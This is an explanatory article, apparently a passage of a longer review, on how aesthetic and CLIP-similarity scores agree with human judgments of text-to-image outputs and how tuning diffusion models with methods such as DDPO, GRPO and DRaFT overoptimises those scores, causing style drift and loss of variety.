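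The aesthetic score did almost as well as ImageReward, although it never receives the prompt. But the 11 generators range from Stable Diffusion 2.0 to FLUX, and the newer ones tend to be better in many ways at once. A score that responds to any of those improvements can rank them roughly correctly, so this result doesn't show that the aesthetic score measures beauty almost as well as people do.

CLIP similarity did about as badly in an earlier test with real users. Kirstain and colleagues took 14,000 choices between images from four generators run at different guidance strengths, 45 variants in all. They used the choices to give each variant an Elo rating, which estimates strength from wins and losses. Ratings based on CLIP similarity had a correlation of 0.31 with those based on the users' choices, compared with 0.79 for PickScore.

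People in these tests chose the image they liked better overall, but CLIP similarity is supposed to measure how well an image matches its caption. Otani and colleagues asked people specifically about that match, for 1,000 COCO captions.

| Images | Mean human rating of the match (1–5) | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| Real photos | 4.78 | 0.76 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 4.35 | 0.78 |
| LAFITE | 3.73 | 0.82 |
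| CogView2 | 3.55 | 0.68 |
| GLIDE | 2.96 | 0.68 |

LAFITE isn't an ordinary generator because its training loss used CLIP, which probably explains why it has the highest CLIPScore. But even without LAFITE, Stable Diffusion has a slightly higher CLIPScore than the real photos, though people rated the photos clearly higher. Dividing these CLIPScores by 2.5 gives average cosines of about 0.31 for Stable Diffusion and 0.30 for the photos.

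Otani and colleagues conclude that CLIPScore is "already saturated" and may no longer be useful for evaluating the best generators. Beyond about 0.3, a higher average no longer means that people see a better match. The word "saturated" is misleading because the score can still go higher, and images made to fool CLIP have reached cosines of 0.54.

Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, also asked people about each quality separately. Their benchmark, HEIM, covered 26 generators, and at least five people rated each image on a five-point scale. CLIPScore correlated at 0.42 with ratings of how well images matched their descriptions, and the aesthetic score correlated at 0.39 with ratings of how pleasing the images were. If these are ordinary linear correlations, CLIPScore accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in its ratings and the aesthetic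 score for about 15 percent. Lee and colleagues call the agreement weak, "particularly for aesthetics", though the two correlations are almost the same.

The aesthetic score's 0.39 in HEIM is much lower than its 0.76 in Ma and colleagues' ranking. This may be partly because most of the HEIM generators were versions of Stable Diffusion and so were closer in quality. The question was also different, since Ma and colleagues' annotators considered the prompt and the image's overall coherence as well as its looks. The HEIM figure is closer to the predictor's 0.29 on the ERIA-1K benchmark, where trained raters judged individual images.

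### Checking what the prompt asked for

CLIP similarity matches human ratings better when people are judging whether an image is correct. *GenEval* (2023) introduced an automatic check of whether an image contains the requested objects, and compared both this check and CLIPScore with human judgments. CLIPScore agreed with the annotators 80 percent of the time. On the 860 images where all five annotators agreed, CLIPScore matched their answer 87 percent of the time, and the new check matched it 91 percent of the time.

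These figures probably overstate how well CLIPScore agrees with people. The researchers converted its scores to yes-or-no answers using the cut-off that worked best for each type of task, which someone without human labels couldn't do. They also tried several CLIP networks and used the one that best matched human judgments. The percentages also depend on the mix of correct and incorrect images. If three quarters of the images for some task were wrong, a scorer that rejected everything would be right 75 percent of the time. CLIPScore was 22 points behind the new check on counting, where CLIP's training does little to encourage learning exact numbers.

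*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) tested scorers on T2I-CompBench++, a set of prompts that combine objects, attributes and relations. CLIP similarity was not among the best scorers in any category. The aesthetic score, which ignores the prompt, was weak throughout.

Scorers that need more computation did not solve the problem. Some of them use a model that takes both images and text to answer a series of questions about the picture, such as whether the cup is red. These scorers were competitive, but ImageReward and HPS (the predecessor of HPSv2) sometimes beat them, and no scorer was best in every category. HPS matched human ratings best on non-spatial relations, and it is a version of CLIP retrained on human preferences. The weak results of CLIP similarity therefore can't be due entirely to comparing two embeddings.

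### Which comparisons the scores support

Neither score means the same thing for every prompt. Product pictures tend to get lower aesthetic scores than other images, which is why Ma and colleagues selected the top tenth within each category. If one generator makes portraits and another makes product pictures, comparing their average aesthetic scores is a poor way to tell which is better. Similarly, a CLIP cosine that indicates a good match for one prompt may not indicate one for another. Otani and colleagues give examples of images whose CLIPScores have little to do with how well they fit their captions.

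When generators are given the same prompts, the aesthetic score can roughly rank those that differ clearly in quality, but not those that are close in quality. CLIP similarity can help find images that lack the prompt's main object, or generators that often leave it out. A small difference in CLIP similarity between two good generators is not evidence that one follows prompts better.

When one generator makes two images from the same prompt, aesthetic scores and CLIP similarity only weakly predict which one a person would choose. The ImageReward test is the closest to this case because all its images came from Stable Diffusion. In that test, aesthetic scores matched the human choice only 57 percent of the time, and CLIP similarity 55 percent. Many tuning methods depend on this comparison because they make a generator more likely to produce the higher-scoring of its own images.

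## How a score is turned into an optimisation signal

A program can use a score to choose among finished images, to retrain the generator, or to steer a single image during generation. Some methods need only the score, while others also need its gradient, which gives the change in score for a small change to each pixel. The methods also differ in how far they can move images away from what the original generator would produce.

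### Keeping the best images, and training on them

Best-of-n generates n images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. It has a built-in limit. If the original generator produces an image x with probability density p(x), and F(x) is the share of its images for that prompt that score lower than x, then best-of-n produces x with density

n · F(x)^(n−1) · p(x)

Best-of-n sampling generates n images and returns the one with the highest score, so no image becomes more than n times as likely as before. If the generator makes a particular abnormal, high-scoring picture once in a million attempts, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million runs. The average score also rises slowly with n. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of 4 images is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.77 above, and the best of 1,000 is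 3.24 above.

Reward-weighted regression makes the gain permanent by training the generator on its own better images. The generator makes a batch of images, the scorer rates them, and ordinary denoising training continues on that batch, with each image's loss multiplied by a weight

weight = exp(β · r) / Z

Here r is the reward, β sets how much a high reward counts, and Z makes the weights add up to 1. A simpler version gives every image above a cut-off the same weight and discards the rest. Black and colleagues tested both versions with 10,000 images per round, and in the simpler one they kept the top tenth of images for each prompt.

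They point out that the theory behind the weighting assumes a loss based on the exact probability of each image, while the denoising loss only approximates it. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, also object that the weights can't be negative. The method can ignore a bad image, but it can't train the generator away from one, and far more possible images are bad than good.

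### Denoising as a series of decisions

Black and colleagues' own method, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), works with the probability of each denoising step instead of the probability of the finished image. The latter is too hard to compute, because many different paths from noise could lead to the same picture. A single step is easy. The network computes a mean μ_θ for the next, slightly cleaner image, and the sampler adds random noise of a known size σ_t:

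p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = N(μ_θ(x_t, c, t), σ_t² I)

N stands for a normal distribution, and I means that the noise is independent and equally strong in every position. In reinforcement learning terms, each step is a decision by the generator. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the next image. The reward is zero until the last step, when it equals the score of the finished image.

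Training should raise the average reward J(θ). Write τ for a whole path from noise to picture. Since the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p,

∇J = ∇ ∫ p_θ(τ) r dτ = ∫ p_θ(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ) r dτ

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum over steps. The starting noise doesn't depend on the weights and drops out. That leaves

∇J = E[ Σ_t ∇log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) · r(x_0, c) ]

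where E is an average over paths that the generator actually samples. Statisticians call this the score-function estimator, though "score" here has nothing to do with the aesthetic score. The reward enters only as a number, so DDPO also works with rewards that have no gradient, such as the size of a JPEG file.

For a normal distribution, the gradient of log p with respect to the mean points from the mean towards the value the sampler drew. If an image gets a high reward, the update therefore moves each step's mean towards the noisy image sampled at that step. If the reward is low, the update moves the mean away. Black and colleagues judge rewards as high or low separately for each prompt, by subtracting a running average of that prompt's rewards and dividing by their standard deviation.

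The weakness is that a single number is the only feedback on 50 steps, although many of the random choices in those steps had little effect on the result. It takes many images to average out their effects.

The formula holds only for images made with the current weights, so each batch allows one update. To get more from a batch, DDPO's other version uses importance sampling, which multiplies each term by the ratio

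ρ_t = p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) / p_θold(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

where θold stands for the weights that produced the batch. If an update has made a step twice as likely, that step counts double. The estimate becomes unreliable when the two sets of weights differ too much, so DDPO clips the ratio, a technique from an older algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). With A for the normalised reward, the loss for a step is

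−min( ρ_t A, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

With clipping, once a step that led to a good picture has become more likely by the fraction ε, making it still more likely no longer lowers the loss. Black and colleagues found that ε had to be much smaller than is usual in reinforcement learning, and set it to 0.0001. Clipping limits only how far the model moves on one batch. They used batches of 256 images and made four updates on each. A run of 50,000 images had about 195 batches, over which small movements in the same direction could add up.

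For the same number of scored images, DDPO reached higher rewards than reward-weighted regression on the aesthetic score and on two file-size rewards. The importance-sampling version of DDPO did slightly better than the score-function version, probably because it allowed more updates. Reward-weighted regression improved when it drew fresh images more often, but it never matched DDPO. Clark and colleagues later reported that the original aesthetic results came from a faulty implementation of the reward. Black reran the experiment for them, and the corrected run reached an aesthetic score of 7.4 after 50,000 scored images. The file-size rewards don't use the aesthetic code, so those results still support DDPO's advantage.

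### Comparing images within a group

Newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, use flow matching. The network predicts a velocity v, which is how fast and in which direction each number in the noisy image should change, and the sampler follows it without adding noise. The seed then determines the whole path, so DDPO's ratio of probabilities has no meaning. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) describes a basic conflict between this deterministic sampling and the random exploration that reinforcement learning requires.

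*Flow-GRPO* (2025) puts the randomness back. Rearranged from the version in *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026), a step of size h becomes

x_{t−h} = x_t − h v − (σ_t² h / 2t) ε̂ + σ_t √h ε

Time runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished image). The first two terms are the ordinary deterministic step. In the remaining terms, ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise in the image and ε is fresh noise. The sampler removes a little more noise than usual and adds new noise, in amounts that leave the distribution of images at every noise level unchanged. DanceGRPO, also from 2025, makes the same conversion from a deterministic sampler to a random one.

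Both methods then apply group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers had used to train language models. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, and each image's reward becomes an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

*AdaGRPO* (2026) calls GRPO "value-free" because it needs no separate network to predict the reward. GRPO puts the advantages into the same kind of clipped loss as DDPO (*CLEAR*, 2026). It therefore differs from DDPO mainly in adding noise and in averaging over the current group instead of over past images.

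Suppose four images have aesthetic scores of 5.6, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.3. The average is 5.9 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the advantages are about −1.2, −0.4, 0 and 1.6. If the scores were 5.87, 5.89, 5.90 and 5.94, the differences would be a tenth as large, but the advantages would be the same. Dividing by the standard deviation turns differences that nobody could see into a training signal as strong as one from larger differences. GRPO also relies on comparing images from the same prompt, where aesthetic scores and CLIP similarity only weakly predict people's choices.

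Much of the follow-up work tries to reduce the computation needed. *Flow-GRPO* trains on images made in 10 steps, which are rougher but still good enough to compare. *FlowSE-GRPO* (2026), which applies the method to cleaning up speech recordings, adds randomness to a few early steps and trains only on those, as some image methods do. *Neighbor GRPO* avoids converting the steps to random ones.

### Following the scorer's gradient

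Clark and colleagues' method, direct reward fine-tuning (DRaFT), calculates the gradient of the picture's score, which measures how a small change in each of the generator's weights would change that score. It does this by backpropagation, which works backwards from the score to the weights.

The calculation starts with the direction in which the image's embedding should move to raise the score. For the aesthetic score, this is the predictor's weight vector w, and for CLIP similarity, it is the prompt's embedding. The rest of the calculation finds changes to the generator's weights that move the embedding in that direction.

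DDPO gets one number, the score, from each image. Backpropagation through the scorer also gives the gradient of the score with respect to each colour value of each pixel, which is 786,432 numbers for a 512 by 512 image. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each value to raise the score, so backpropagation can improve the generator without first sampling a better image by chance.

The full calculation needs a lot of memory. Clark and colleagues reduce this by storing only the noisy image at each step and recomputing the rest when needed. They also freeze the original weights and train small added matrices, a technique called LoRA. DRaFT-K goes further by sending the gradient back through only the last K steps. This turned out to help learning too, as they found when they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 with each method:

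| Method | Path of the gradient | HPSv2 score reached |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | – | 0.270 |
| DRaFT | All 50 steps | 0.303 |
| DRaFT-10 | Last 10 steps | 0.343 |
| DRaFT-5 | Last 5 steps | 0.350 |
| DRaFT-1 | Last step | 0.347 |
| DRaFT-LV | Last step, repeated with fresh noise | 0.354 |
| ReFL | One prediction from a random late step | 0.343 |

These numbers measure how well each method raises its own reward, not whether it makes better pictures. On the aesthetic score, results also declined once K went above 10. Long paths probably do worse because the gradient explodes as it passes back through more steps.

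Training through only the last sampling step still changes the whole image, because the generator uses the same weights at every step. When Clark and colleagues used the tuned weights only near the end of sampling, the images did not change substantially unless those weights were used for at least the last 10 to 20 steps.

DRaFT-LV ("low variance") gets more training signal from each finished picture. It adds a little noise to the picture, removes it in one step, scores the result and calculates the gradient, then repeats this with different noise. With two rounds per picture, it learned about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 while using about 10 percent more computation.

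ReFL, which came from the ImageReward paper, never finishes the picture during training. It stops at a random step near the end, estimates the clean image in one jump, and scores that estimate:

x̂_0 = (x_t − σ_t ε_θ(x_t, c, t)) / α_t

Here α_t and σ_t are the weights of the image and the noise in the mixture. The gradient passes through this one prediction. If ReFL always stopped at the last step, it would be the same as DRaFT-1.

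Clark and colleagues report that their methods raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, in a comparison that uses Black's corrected results. Their chart measures speed in images scored rather than hours. If the factor applies to the score of 7.4 that DDPO reached after 50,000 images, DRaFT reached it with fewer than 250.

*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller but still large difference on a newer generator, FLUX, tuned on HPSv2.1. The two backpropagation methods, ReFL and DRaFT-LV, took 16 and 24 GPU-hours, while DanceGRPO took 480, or 20 to 30 times as long. All three ended with almost the same reward (0.296 to 0.298, up from 0.289). Shen and colleagues wrote their own versions of ReFL and DRaFT-LV, so more careful versions might give different figures.

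### Steering one image at a time

The scorer's gradient can also change a picture without changing the generator. Universal guidance estimates the clean image at every denoising step, scores the estimate, and shifts the noisy image in the direction that raises the score. Clark and colleagues note as a drawback that early estimates are blurry and unlike the images scorers are trained on.

Noise optimisation changes the starting noise instead. The program generates a picture, sends the gradient back through all the denoising steps to the noise, adjusts the noise and repeats. Clark and colleagues adjusted the noise 20 times per picture, which made generation about 60 times slower. They rescaled the noise each time to keep its overall strength normal, but the search can still settle on noise that random sampling would almost never produce, so the n-fold limit of best-of-n doesn't apply.

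A person can also search for a better prompt. In Clark and colleagues' search, the prompt with the highest aesthetic scores described a beautiful oil painting with cinematic lighting at golden hour.

Black and colleagues compared universal guidance with DDPO on 50 images each for the prompt "wolf".

| Method | Average aesthetic score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 5.95 | 0.03 |
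| Universal guidance | 6.14 | 0.05 |
| DDPO after 20,000 scored images | 6.63 | 0.03 |

The test used only one prompt, with guidance settings recommended for a different task. It also comes from the paper with the faulty aesthetic results, and Clark and colleagues don't say whether the fault affected this table.

Black and colleagues didn't include best-of-n, but we can estimate its results from the table. A standard error of 0.03 over 50 images implies a standard deviation of about 0.21. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 16 wolf images would average about 6.3, which already beats guidance. Guidance took almost two minutes per image and ordinary generation four seconds, so in the same time the original generator could make about 30 images, the best of which would average about 6.4. Matching DDPO's average would take roughly 1,000 images for every one kept, though because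 of rounding in the standard error, the number could be anywhere from about 200 to 10,000. DDPO generates its 20,000 training images once and then needs only four seconds per image.

### Which route is more prone to reward hacking?

Gradients point directly to whatever raises the score, so they speed up training but also help find the scorer's flaws. When Freiberger and colleagues searched for images that fool CLIP, they reached higher cosine similarities using CLIP's weights than using its scores alone. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that ReFL and DRaFT achieved high aesthetic scores, but their images fitted the prompts much less well and became much less varied.

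Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to training only through late denoising steps, as methods such as ReFL and DRaFT-K do. These steps determine texture and colour more than layout. To test this explanation, they tuned three models on PickScore with the same gradient-based method, one on the noisiest quarter of the process, one on the least noisy quarter and one on all of it. For 200 prompts, annotators marked the image that looked most oversaturated, oversmoothed or short of detail. The model tuned on the least noisy quarter did clearly worst. Since all three models were tuned with gradients, the result doesn't show that gradient-free methods are safer.

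Other results suggest that reinforcement learning methods such as DDPO and PPO aren't much safer than methods that backpropagate through the scorer. In Kang and colleagues' tests, DDPO never reached the aesthetic scores of ReFL and DRaFT, yet its images also lost variety quickly. In a second experiment, the number of aesthetic scores was limited and every method included a penalty for moving away from the original generator. A PPO method raised the aesthetic score to 6.63, with an average ImageReward of −1.35, where higher is better. Two methods that backpropagated through a learned copy of the scorer reached 7.49 and 7.80, with ImageReward at −1.08 and −1.69. PPO thus did about as much damage for a much smaller gain, although its results varied widely between runs. Kang and colleagues' own method also uses gradients, and its two versions reached 7.87 with ImageReward above 1.

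In a more extreme case, Fan and colleagues tested RAFT, which trains a generator on its own highest-scoring images, with CLIP similarity as the reward. CLIP similarity barely rose, by less than 0.001, but a measure of the images' variety fell from 5.08 to 1.85.

Shen and colleagues' comparison on FLUX is useful because the methods reached nearly the same reward. Annotators rated 5.3 percent of the original generator's images excellent overall, compared with 4.7 percent for DRaFT-LV, 3.7 percent for DanceGRPO and 3.1 percent for ReFL. DanceGRPO, which doesn't use the scorer's gradient, ranked between DRaFT-LV and ReFL, which both use it.

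So backpropagation is riskier for a given number of training steps, because it raises the reward much more in those steps. At a given reward, these studies don't show a consistent difference in risk between the methods. Whoever runs the tuning can stop a fast method early, but has to notice the problem sooner.

### Rewards in one study, checks in another

Recent research still uses the two scores both as training rewards and for evaluation. In 2025, Kang and colleagues used the LAION aesthetic score as a training reward for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and checked the results with learned preference models. Fan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 on CLIP similarity and used the aesthetic score only as a held-out score. Their method, which also trains the generator away from low-scoring images, raised average CLIP similarity from 0.29 to 0.33 and the aesthetic score from 5.53 to 6.27.

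Shen and colleagues used HPSv2.1 as their main reward and held out Aesthetic Predictor V2.5, the SigLIP-based successor to LAION's model. In side experiments, they trained on V2.5 and on similarity from a larger CLIP network, which improved the images only a little. They write that DanceGRPO combines CLIPScore with HPSv2.1 so that one scorer's bias toward dark images offsets the other's bias toward oversaturated ones.

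When reading a results table, it matters whether a score was used in training or only for evaluation. Kang and colleagues trained to raise the aesthetic score, so their 7.9 shows that the optimisation worked. The 6.27 from Fan and colleagues is more informative about the images because their training never used that score, though both scores depend on CLIP.

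## What images become when each score is maximised

Generators tuned on the aesthetic score first change the style of their pictures and then lose variety. Generators tuned on CLIP similarity have to keep their pictures somewhat related to the prompt, but the pictures can also get worse while the score rises. Much of the evidence is sample pictures that the researchers chose and described themselves, so it is better for showing that these changes can happen than for estimating how often they do.

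### Animals that turn into drawings

Black and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the aesthetic score with very short prompts, each naming one of 45 common animals. Tuning changed the generator's output from naturalistic pictures to what their September 2023 blog post describes as minimalist black-and-white line drawings. The post shows nine animals, each generated with the same random seed before and after tuning. Black and colleagues took this change to show which kinds of image the predictor scores higher.

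The two file-size rewards are a useful comparison because anyone who knows how JPEG compression works can predict what should raise them. When rewarded for small files, the tuned generator removed the background and blurred what was left. When rewarded for large files, it added fine noise, sharp edges and sometimes extra animals. The method clearly finds changes that raise the reward. Nobody can predict which changes will raise the aesthetic score, so the drawings that resulted from maximising it seemed to reveal something new about the predictor.

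The drawings come from partway through training. For their sample pictures, Black and colleagues chose by eye the last saved version of each model before it began to deteriorate. According to the blog post, further training eventually destroyed any meaningful image content in every task they tried.

### The error in the scorer

In a footnote to the same post, Black and colleagues admit that the aesthetic scorer "was not exactly… correct", which undermines the discovery. The error came from an interaction between Google's TPU chips, a number format and CLIP's image network.

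The format, bfloat16, stores each number in 16 bits and keeps only two or three significant digits, so a stored number can be off by up to about 0.4 percent. CLIP's image network passes its results through many layers, and each layer works with the rounded results of the one before. The final embedding was therefore e + δ instead of e, where δ is the accumulated error, and the linear predictor turned it into

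faulty score = w·(e + δ) + b = s + w·δ

w·δ can affect training because δ depends on the image; adding the same amount to every score would make no difference. If the rounding added half a point to bare line drawings and nothing to photographs, tuning would favour line drawings even when the correct predictor rated the two equally, because the optimiser maximises the score the program returns, including any error in it.

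Black planned to rerun the aesthetic experiments without the error and expected the line drawings to disappear. Black and colleagues changed their description of the results from "stylized line drawings" in the first version of their paper to "artistic drawings" in the current one. So the images apparently still shifted from naturalistic pictures towards art, but without the bare lines.

The error probably accounts for the bare lines, and the predictor for the general move from photographs towards art. Evidence from outside the experiment fits this reading. When Taylor and colleagues scored the Metropolitan Museum's collection with the predictor, 21 percent of the images in European Paintings scored 6 or higher, against 0.7 percent in Drawings and Prints. Drawings and Prints holds much besides line drawings, but its scores give no reason to think that the predictor rates sparse black-and-white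 lines highest. The best prompt Clark and colleagues found for raising the score asked for an oil painting in golden light, which is nearly the opposite of a minimalist line drawing.

Low precision is a bigger problem in the scorer than in the generator, because rounding in the scorer changes the scores that the generator is trained to maximise. Clark and colleagues converted Stable Diffusion's weights to bfloat16 during training. This rounding slightly changes which pictures the generator makes, but a correct scorer still gives those pictures the right scores. Anyone using a tuned generator to learn which images a predictor scores highly should therefore first compare the training program's scores with those of another implementation on the same images.

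### Beyond the 45 animals

The new style spread beyond the animals used in training. Black and colleagues also tracked the average reward on 38 other animals and 50 everyday objects, such as a toaster, a chair and a coffee cup. The reward rose for both groups, though less for the objects.

The style may carry over to other subjects because the score ignores the prompt. Whatever makes a drawn wolf score well can also make a drawn toaster score well, since w is the same for both. But when Clark and colleagues tuned a generator on the same 45 animals with HPSv2, which does take the prompt into account, the resulting style also carried over. A generator uses the same weights for every prompt, which alone may be enough to spread a style.

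Tuning a generator on a narrow set of prompts changes the images it makes for other prompts. Someone who tunes one to make prettier animals should also check its images of unrelated subjects, such as household appliances.

The choice of scorer strongly affects style. Clark and colleagues used the same method and the same animal prompts to tune models on the aesthetic score, PickScore and HPSv2, then compared pictures made from the same seeds. The three rewards led to quite different images, and those from HPSv2 were generally more colourful and less photorealistic. The tuning method therefore can't be the only source of the look people associate with tuned generators.

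A change of style can also come from the generator rather than the scorer. In another experiment by Black and colleagues, the reward measured only whether a picture showed what the prompt described, such as a bear washing dishes. Nearly all the pictures became more cartoon-like, although nothing in the reward was meant to favour cartoons. The researchers suspect that Stable Diffusion's training data showed animals doing human chores mostly in illustrations, so a cartoon was the easiest way for the generator to satisfy the prompt. Similarly, drawings may have been the high-scoring style that the generator could reach most easily in the aesthetic run, and another generator might have reached a different one.

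### From better pictures to one picture

Clark and colleagues tuned the same generator on the same animals by following the scorer's gradient. They used batches of 4 images for 2,000 steps, or about 8,000 images in all, which took an hour and a half on four TPU chips. From looking at samples, they judged that the pictures improved at first, but that the generator later collapsed to making very similar pictures. These similar pictures all had high scores.

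This is diversity collapse, the loss of variety that occurs when a tuned model produces nearly the same image for different seeds or prompts. The reward formula gives a simple reason to expect it. With r for the reward, tuning tries to raise

J = average of r(x) over all prompts and seeds

The average aesthetic score J can't exceed the score of x*, the highest-scoring image the generator can make. J therefore reaches its maximum when every prompt and every seed produces x*, and any lower-scoring image brings the average down. Because the aesthetic score doesn't depend on the prompt, the same x* is best whether the prompt asks for a wolf, a bee or a goose.

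This argument applies to any reward that doesn't depend on the prompt, linear or not. When the reward does depend on the prompt, the best image can differ between prompts, but generating different images for different seeds still doesn't increase the reward.

The linear formula also limits how different the embeddings of high-scoring images can be. If two embeddings are both at an angle θ to w and their components perpendicular to w are unrelated, their cosine similarity is cos²θ on average. Its minimum is 2cos²θ − 1, when those components point in opposite directions.

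| Cosine of each image with w | Average cosine between two images | Lowest possible cosine between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A moderately high score therefore allows a lot of variety, and only scores near the maximum force the embeddings together. Real images are more alike than the middle column implies, because CLIP crowds all image embeddings into one region. Clark and colleagues don't report how close their images came to w, so this explanation of the collapse is an inference. If the images were still far from w, the first cause is more likely, that training found one successful kind of picture and kept reinforcing it.

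Two attempts to prevent the collapse say more about its cause. In the first, Clark and colleagues added dropout to the aesthetic predictor, so that during training it randomly set up to 95 percent of its internal values to zero. The idea was to keep the generator from relying on a particular weakness of the scorer. The images collapsed anyway. For a linear predictor this is what the mathematics suggests. Dropout scales up the values it keeps, so that the average output stays the same:

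average of s with dropout = s without dropout

The gradient is also the same on average. Dropout therefore makes each training step noisier, but the steps still push the embeddings towards w on average. In a network with activation functions, the average could change, and dropout might have a larger effect.

In the second attempt, the researchers added a reward for differences between the images in a batch. They measured the differences first by the distance between pixel values and then by LPIPS, a neural network's estimate of how different two images look to people. Neither measure solved the problem. A large weight on LPIPS made the images more varied, but it lowered the aesthetic score and could make them overly stylised. The extra reward was another proxy, and exaggerating the style of each image is one way to increase it.

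### Whether a gain on one score carries over to another

Sample pictures can show that a generator has gone wrong, but they don't provide a number for comparing methods. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring overoptimisation by cross-reward generalisation. They tune a generator on one score and test it on others not used in the tuning. If the trained score keeps rising while the others fall, they count this as overoptimisation.

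Zhang and colleagues also offer two explanations for why gains on one reward fail to carry over to others. Existing methods reward only the finished picture and ignore the steps that produced it, and networks trained by reinforcement learning tend to overfit to their early experiences. They report that their own method, which addresses both problems, balances fast learning and generalisation across rewards better than earlier methods.

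Clark and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 in several ways and measured every version with HPSv2. Their figures show how large the loss between two scores can be.

| Tuning | HPSv2 with DRaFT-1 | HPSv2 with DRaFT-LV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.270 |
| On HPSv2, with HPSv2's own training prompts | 0.347 | 0.354 |
| On HPSv2, with prompts from Pick-a-Pic | 0.333 | 0.335 |
| On PickScore | 0.288 | 0.287 |

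About 80 percent of the gain remained with different prompts, but only 21 to 23 percent remained with a different score, even though both scorers start from the same CLIP network.

The remaining gain still matters, because it gave the generator tuned on PickScore an HPSv2 score of 0.287, higher than the best untuned generator in the comparison (0.279). The missing 80 percent isn't necessarily reward hacking, since HPSv2 and PickScore learned from different people and can legitimately reward different things. But scores near 0.35 are far above those of any untuned generator, and the researchers note that pictures from a version tuned only on HPSv2 were less varied and less photorealistic.

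Black and colleagues used the aesthetic score to check a generator tuned on ImageReward. Within 25,000 scored images, the score dropped for one of the four prompts, "four wolves in the park". They describe this as significant overoptimisation that was neither severe nor unreasonably fast. The drop doesn't show whether the wolves looked worse to people. The aesthetic score doesn't measure how many wolves there are, so it would fall for a picture that gained the right number of wolves but lost some of its style.

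### When the two scores pull apart

For the aesthetic score and CLIP similarity, it is possible to calculate when raising one should lower the other, at least for the embeddings. Write u for w scaled to length one, e for the image's embedding and p for the prompt's. If a small change turns e towards u, CLIP similarity rises when

u·p > (u·e)(e·p)

and falls when the inequality goes the other way. The condition for the reverse case, in which e turns towards p and the aesthetic score rises or falls, is exactly the same. So at the start of training, the two scores either help each other or hurt each other. Which one happens depends on the prompt. A text such as "a beautiful oil painting of a wolf" may well have an embedding with a larger cosine to w than "a wolf" does, and then the two goals would agree for longer.

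They can agree at first and conflict later. Take the invented example from earlier, with w = (2, 1, 2), b = 5, a photo of a dog on a beach at (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the text "a dog by the sea" at (0.8, 0.6, 0). Turning the photo's embedding steadily towards w gives these scores:

| Aesthetic score | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|
| 7.0 (the original photo) | 0.960 |
| 7.3 | 0.968 |
| 7.5 | 0.960 |
| 8.0 (the maximum) | 0.733 |

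Both scores improve until the aesthetic score reaches about 7.3. After 7.5, the image fits its prompt worse than the original photo did. Someone who checked CLIP similarity only early in the run would conclude that the tuning was harmless. Real tuning changes pictures and can't turn an embedding in an arbitrary direction, so actual curves may look different. But the example shows that the two scores can conflict even when the tuning method has no flaws.

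If scores are normally distributed, picking the best of 16 images from an untuned generator raises the score used for selection by 1.77 standard deviations on average. A second score, whose correlation with the first is r among the generator's images for that prompt, changes by an average of 1.77 × r standard deviations. It falls by about 0.18 if r = −0.1 and doesn't change if r = 0. Selection therefore causes a trade-off only if the two scores are already negatively correlated among the untuned generator's images. Tuning can cause one even if they aren't, because it moves the generator to images for which the old correlation no longer holds.

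### CLIP similarity as the target

People generated images by maximising CLIP similarity before anyone tuned diffusion models on rewards. In 2021, programs such as VQGAN+CLIP took an image generator that didn't accept text and gradually adjusted its input until CLIP gave the picture a high similarity to the prompt. On a modern scorer, the pictures compare fairly well with those of early diffusion models. In the HPSv2 figures that Clark and colleagues reproduce, VQGAN+CLIP averages 0.264, against 0.270 for both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and DALL·E 2. The gap is widest for photographs, at 0.261 against 0.273 for Stable Diffusion. However, HPSv2 is a retrained CLIP network, so it may share some of the weaknesses that such programs exploit.

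The trouble is that such a search can end at an adversarial image, like those that Freiberger and colleagues made to fool CLIP. FuseDream, another method from 2021, tries to avoid such images by scoring many altered copies of each picture instead of the picture alone:

augmented score = average of cos(E(a(x)), p) over random alterations a

Here E is CLIP's image network, and a is a random alteration, such as a small shift or a change of colour. A pattern that fools CLIP may depend on exact pixel values and lose its effect when the picture shifts slightly. A clearly visible raccoon is still recognisable after these changes, so it keeps its score across the altered copies.

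The remedy should therefore work best against fine patterns that people can hardly see, and less well against visible shortcuts. A word written across the picture or an extra raccoon survives a small shift as well as a single raccoon does. The remedy also doesn't change the target, which is still the prompt's embedding, in the region where CLIP puts texts rather than images.

There is little direct evidence on tuning a diffusion model with CLIP similarity. Clark and colleagues tried it briefly with the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes". CLIP similarity rose as intended, but image quality declined after many training steps. They report no human ratings or other scores for this run.

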